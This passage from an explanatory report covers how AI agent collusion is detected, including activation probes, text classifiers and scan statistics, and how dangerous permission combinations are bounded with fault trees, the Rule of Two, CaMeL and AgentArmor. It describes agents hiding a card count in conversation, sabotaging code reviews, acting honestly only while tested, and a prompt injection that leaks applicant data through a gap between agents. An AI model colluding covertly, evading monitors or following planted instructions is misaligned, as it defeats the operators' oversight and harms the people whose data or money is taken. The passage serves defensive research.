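In a blackjack game, one agent hid the card count in casual conversation and another used it to place bets. The best rule for each of four language models detected this with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading the text with examples from the probes' training data, detected the collusion in 11 of 20 such games. Detection was harder in other settings, such as sabotaged code reviews, where the best rule for Llama 3.1 70B caught 38% of the collusion at a 1% false positive rate. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms.

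The probes may also detect less than their high AUROCs suggest. Every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

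Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with the refusers as honest examples. It caught 86% of 1,000 collusion attempts before the vote, with 1% false alarms. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input, its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The input without the instruction was unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the drop.

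In another test, agents received the instruction and could decide whether to follow it. A probe trained to separate agents that followed it from those that refused had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But when used as a monitor, the best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

Reading the conversation would have worked less well. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. After the vote, checking whether anyone had voted for the target gave an AUROC of 0.990, so a benchmark that scores monitors at that point makes detection look far easier than it is before the vote.

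Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude. To avoid this assumption, Mohsin and Rahman adapted a scan statistic, a method for finding an unusual subset among many items. For each possible group C among n agents, it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

where |C| is the number of agents in the group. The group with the largest S(C) becomes the suspect. For any given size, the best group is simply the highest scorers, so a team of eight agents requires 7 comparisons instead of 254. This method named the colluders exactly, though probably because the probe recognized who had received the instruction.

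A probe that detects instructions is still useful if the monitor can't see the agents' prompts, for example after someone has hijacked an agent. Probes can also detect a goal that was never given as an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents, whose prompts never mentioned it, and the probe separated them from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But the probe's usual threshold flagged 21% and 28% of the runs in two honest comparison groups, so it would need recalibration before use.

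### Does it matter whether the agents intended it?

Harm can also emerge when nobody has given the agents a collusive instruction or goal. Rose and colleagues tested their method on pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work. A software bug prevented the agents from sending enough text to check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something that counted as collusion, but a language model found agents coordinating in words in only 2 of those 229. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues say they don't know whether these agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgment.

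Mohsin and Rahman's probe also scored at chance, 0.50, on published runs of the same kind of task. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 on those runs because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. Whether text or activations reveal more therefore depends on the case.

Rose and colleagues define collusion as agents communicating and then taking actions that the operator considers harmful, whatever the agents intended. Watching each other's past actions counts as communication, so two agents that learn from each other's bids to keep prices high would be colluding. They would have preferred to require that the communication caused the harm, but testing this usually means rerunning the agents without the communication.

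Ignoring intent makes sense when deciding whether to raise an alarm. The city overpays by an average of $5,000 per contract whether the paving agents agreed to bid high together or learned to do so by watching each other. A screen that compares bids can flag both cases, but a probe that looks for an instruction or a goal may find neither when the agents learned by watching.

The cause matters more when deciding how to respond. If someone told the agents to collude, an investigator has to find that person and the instruction. If two reasonable agents produce the pattern because they use the same software, new copies of them will produce it too. The companies would then have to change the software, or the city would have to change the auction. If asphalt has simply become more expensive, nothing needs to be corrected.

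Investigators may be able to rerun an AI agent's decisions, which they can't do with a human manager's. With access to both paving agents, an investigator could close any channel between them and offer them the same contracts again. If the bids then match only half the time, the channel was probably responsible. If they still match, the investigator could give one agent a different language model, and then different cost data, to test whether either explains the match. An agent that recognizes the test might bid honestly until it is over, so the investigator would also have to make the reruns look like ordinary contracts.

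## How can dangerous combinations be assessed before anything happens?

A monitor checks what agents do for signs of harm. The designer of a payroll system can instead start from a possible theft, list the conditions that must all hold for it to succeed, and make sure that they cannot all hold at once. This approach suits conjunctive harm because it works even if none of the conditions looks suspicious.

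### Fault trees and shared causes

Safety engineers draw such lists as fault trees. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains the method for the US nuclear industry. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works backward to its causes, which are joined by AND gates, where every cause must be present, or OR gates, where any one is enough. A simple tree for the $4,800 payment to Dana Ortiz's supposed account has an AND gate over three conditions, two of which have an OR gate below them.

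| Condition (all three needed) | How it can arise (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| The bank account on file is a stranger's | Someone changes it without asking Ortiz |
| Ortiz does not notice in time | She is on leave, or her payslip emails go elsewhere |
| No second person stops the payment | The amount is under the approval limit, or the approver signs without checking |

A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the accident, with none that could be left out. This tree has four, one of which combines an unconfirmed account change, a day of leave and an amount under the limit. A designer has to prevent at least one event in every cut set. One safeguard can sometimes do this for all of them, as requiring Ortiz to confirm a new account would here.

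Suppose each of the three conditions has a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.1³, or 0.001. Now suppose 0.02 of each condition's probability comes from one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that lets a thief bypass all three safeguards. All three conditions then hold together with a probability of at least 0.02, and separate failures add only about 0.0005. The total is about 0.02, some twenty times the first estimate, because multiplying the three probabilities leaves out the shared cause.

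A fourth safeguard that also fails 10% of the time would barely help if the same password bypasses it. The total would fall from 2.05% to 2.00%. The same caution applies to a company that has three monitors, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and concludes that together they miss one in a thousand. If the monitors use the same language model, they will probably miss many of the same attacks. (Dependence has the same effect on safeguards as it has on missing ticket numbers.)

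In the payroll case, the shared cause is the agent's permissions. The agent can edit the bank account, the mailbox and the approval limit, so whoever controls it controls all three safeguards. A thief can also choose when to act. Ortiz may be on leave on only 10% of days, but a clerk who knows her calendar will pick one of those days. The cut sets remain valid against a deliberate attacker, but the multiplied probabilities do not, because they describe accidents.

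A sound calculation is also of little use if an organization won't accept the result. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Rules that depend on earlier access

Accountants have long used separation of duties to prevent one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone. One clerk changes bank accounts and another approves payments, so a theft requires both clerks. A company that gives both jobs to one agent removes that protection, even if every login is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized.

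In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described a more flexible rule called the Chinese Wall. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, traces it to financial consultants who handle confidential information for competing clients. The rule groups competitors into conflict classes. A consultant may start with any oil company, but after opening one oil company's files, she can't open another's. She can still work for a bank. What she may read next depends on what she has already read, and no file is forbidden from the start.

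Two consultants could still pass secrets from one oil company to another. One works for Oil Company A and the bank, and copies A's plans into the bank's files. The other works for Oil Company B and the same bank, and reads them there. The university lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy* sets out a second rule to prevent this, which forbids anyone who can read one company's confidential files from writing to another company's files. Taken literally, the rule would stop a consultant with access to both the bank's and an oil company's confidential files from writing to either, blocking a lot of honest work.

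A payroll version could bar an agent that has changed an employee's bank account from paying that employee anything extra for the next 14 days. Software can enforce this with a list of recent changes, without judging anyone's reasons. But a thief could have one agent change the account and another make the payment, so the company should attach the rule to the employee's record so that it covers every agent.

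### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known list of dangerous conditions for AI agents comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions planted in the content they read, so a prompt injection could make an agent with all three forward its user's private messages.

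Willison distrusts filters that supposedly catch 95% of such attacks. If a filter had an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the system had no way to send data out, more attempts would not help the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

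- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

The payroll agent has all three if it reads emails from outside the company. Under Willison's list, the main danger is that it could email everyone's salaries to a stranger. Blocking it from sending emails would remove that danger, but a message from outside could still cause it to change Ortiz's bank account. Meta's rule covers this too, because editing a bank account changes the state of a system.

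An agent can sometimes switch safely from one pair of properties to another. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. As with the Chinese Wall, what the agent can access later depends on what it has already accessed. For example, a payroll agent could read a supplier's email and then open the payroll records in read-only mode.

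Neither list covers the dishonest clerk. Suppose the agent accepts requests only from payroll staff and never reads outside text. It then has B and C but not A, so Meta's rule allows it to work unsupervised, and all six changes go through. An agent that steals for its own ends would pass in the same way. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

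Supervision may not stop the theft either. A manager who approves the six changes one at a time, between 09:10 and 17:50, sees as little context as a monitor that reads single actions. Meta also warns that people may confirm warnings blindly. An approval screen would help more if it showed every recent change affecting the same employee and any change to the approval limit.

### Following data through a run

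Meta's rule applies to a whole session. Information-flow tracking is more precise because it follows individual pieces of data. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this by separating the plan from the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the travel claim in Ortiz's email, which contains a hidden instruction to change her bank account.

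1. A language model that sees only the clerk's request writes a short program: read the email, extract the amount, and pay it to the account on file.
2. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, labels the amount with its origin and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the amount inherits these labels.
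4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the inputs and allows or blocks the call.

The hidden instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was not given the email. The instruction could still cause the second model to return a false amount. To limit that danger, a policy could, for example, use the labels to block any payment above $500 whose amount came from an email.

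AgentArmor, from ByteDance, leaves the agent free to plan as it goes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, describe how it turns the run so far into a graph of prompts, tool calls, inputs and results. A language model infers which earlier text led to each action. Every item gets a level of confidentiality and a level of integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. When several items feed into one result,

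confidentiality of the result = highest confidentiality among the inputs

integrity of the result = lowest integrity among the inputs

A report that combines confidential salaries with a public calendar is confidential. A bank account number taken partly from an outside email is untrusted, even if the rest came from the payroll system. AgentArmor blocks a step that would send confidential data to a less protected place, or use untrusted data where the action requires trusted data.

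CaMeL's own policies examine one tool call at a time, so they do not naturally express a rule such as "get approval before paying". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and searches every path for a violation. In its notation, the approval rule would be

AG(payment ⇒ approval obtained)

where AG means "in every state on every path". In one test, the researchers changed a safe plan for a security agent in seven ways, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result says little about how often either system would stop a real attack.

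A clerk who makes six separate requests would get six separate programs, each with one harmless step. CaMeLoT could catch the theft only if it had a record of the earlier programs. Labels alone would not help, because every value came from an authorized clerk. Flow tracking also cannot follow a connection that leaves no visible link in the data, such as the one between a raised approval limit and a payment just below it.

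### Protection and lost usefulness

Wang and colleagues compared their system, AgentArmor, with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 41% of the time with no defense, 3% with AgentArmor and never with CaMeL. But the agent completed 73% of harmless tasks with no defense, 72% with AgentArmor and 48% with CaMeL.

AgentArmor's small loss applies only when nobody is attacking. It stops the whole run when it detects an attack, and in tests with attacks, an agent using GPT-4o completed 48% of its tasks. An attacker who can't steal anything could therefore still block the agent's work. AgentArmor's protection also depends on a language model correctly inferring what caused each action. Most of its failures came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Forbidding this stopped more attacks but also more legitimate work.

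*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. In one set-up, each agent ran CaMeL separately. In another, called multi-CaMeL, the agents also had to pass instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. The table shows four of the five models.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Harmless tasks done, no defense | Harmless tasks done, CaMeL | Harmless tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
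|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% | 27% |

For Fable 5, the share of harmless tasks is based only on the 45 of 97 that it did not refuse. CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks across all five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL stopped every attack.

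The two strongest models lost much less usefulness than the next two, but they also had little room to become safer on this test. GPT-5.5 completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL and was no safer by this measure, because no attack had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition, so the benchmark's attacks are probably too weak to show the full benefit. They ran CaMeL without any policies on labels. The lost usefulness comes mostly from having to write the program before seeing the data, and blocking combinations of labels could reduce usefulness further.

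The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited a gap between agents. In one demonstration, with three agents that were each secure individually, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague named Julie. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first agent treated the database text as untrusted data and passed it to a coordinating agent, which also treated it as untrusted but then included it in a request to the third agent. The third agent trusted the whole request and emailed the data to the outsider.

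### When too many things carry a warning label

Labels also spread. If the payroll agent reads Ortiz's salary, a cautious system marks everything the agent writes afterward as confidential, including a reminder about the office party. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes its end point, where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

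Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread through teams of agents. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that carry a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links, because the coordinator accumulates everyone's labels. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents lowered the share, and so did spreading the work over more agents. However, linking every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and a company would have to monitor them all.

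No arrangement eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. The simulation used no language models, and a labeled call is not necessarily blocked, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much the labels would restrict a real system. *Sightline* (2026) tests one way to reduce label creep, by estimating which inputs influenced an output and dropping the labels of the others. With a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed half of the label creep at an episode miss rate of 3.9%. This makes the system more usable, but its protection depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

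### Estimating how close a run is to harm

A system can estimate how likely a run is to reach a dangerous combination instead of forbidding the combination. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes each moment of a run by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Fixed rules use these facts to assign one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run counts as violated if the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

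The researchers then treat the run as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. Let P be the table of one-step probabilities, estimated from past runs. The chance of a violation within h steps is the entry in Pʰ for the current level and "violated". From the mild level, for example, a run has a 13% chance of reaching a violation in one step, a 74% chance of staying put and a 13% chance of becoming elevated. An elevated run has a 7% chance of a violation at the next step. The chance within two steps is therefore

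0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

and within five steps it is 46%.

The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task and raises an alarm when the estimated risk is high enough. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with 11.8% false alarms. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% with 38.2% false alarms.

Those figures are less impressive given how much violations varied by type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. Flagging every run of the first two types and none of the others would catch 97% of violations and wrongly flag 12% of the runs without one. The monitor may therefore have learned little beyond which tasks usually involve sending sensitive data.

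The definition of a violation is also too broad. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their system does not check the content of what an agent sends, so an email with its private details removed can still count as a leak. An ordinary payroll run would probably count as a violation too, since it involves sensitive data, a network and payments that are hard to reverse. The same problem affects their finding that every agent left running will eventually violate safety. That finding follows from a model in which risk almost never falls and every risk level carries some chance of a violation. Real tasks end, so an agent may finish before a violation occurs.

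### Useful agents and unforeseen combinations

The main drawback of all these rules, as the payday example shows, is that they forbid combinations that useful agents often need. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, search its owner's mail and send replies, which gives it all three of Meta's properties. Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is impractical. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attacker, each blocked 17 of them.

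A rule against a specific combination of actions can be strict without causing much disruption, because the combination is rare even when its parts are routine. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 20 change bank accounts in a typical month, and makes 50 one-off payments a month. Forbidding the agent to do both jobs would affect all 70 actions. The 14-day rule affects only one-off payments to people who have just changed accounts. If the two events are unrelated, about 1% of recipients will have changed accounts in the previous two weeks, so the rule will delay about one honest payment every two months, and someone can phone the employee each time.

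Such a rule works whether the agent is obeying a thief, pursuing its own goal or making an honest mistake. A payment delay applies whatever reason is on file, whereas a plausible reason can mislead a monitor that judges intent. The agent can change the approval limit and the log setting, but it must not be able to change this rule.

A list of dangerous combinations still covers only what its designer thought of. The 14-day rule would miss the theft of Ortiz's ordinary salary, which needs no extra payment, and it would miss an invented employee, whose bank account never changes. The designer can reduce these gaps by looking for a condition that many thefts share. These two thefts and the one the rule was written for all send money to an account the company has never paid before, so a week's delay and a phone call before the first payment to any new account would cover all three. Those checks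 would not stop a thief who has the agent order laptops to a new address. Someone would have to foresee that theft separately, or a monitor would have to detect it.
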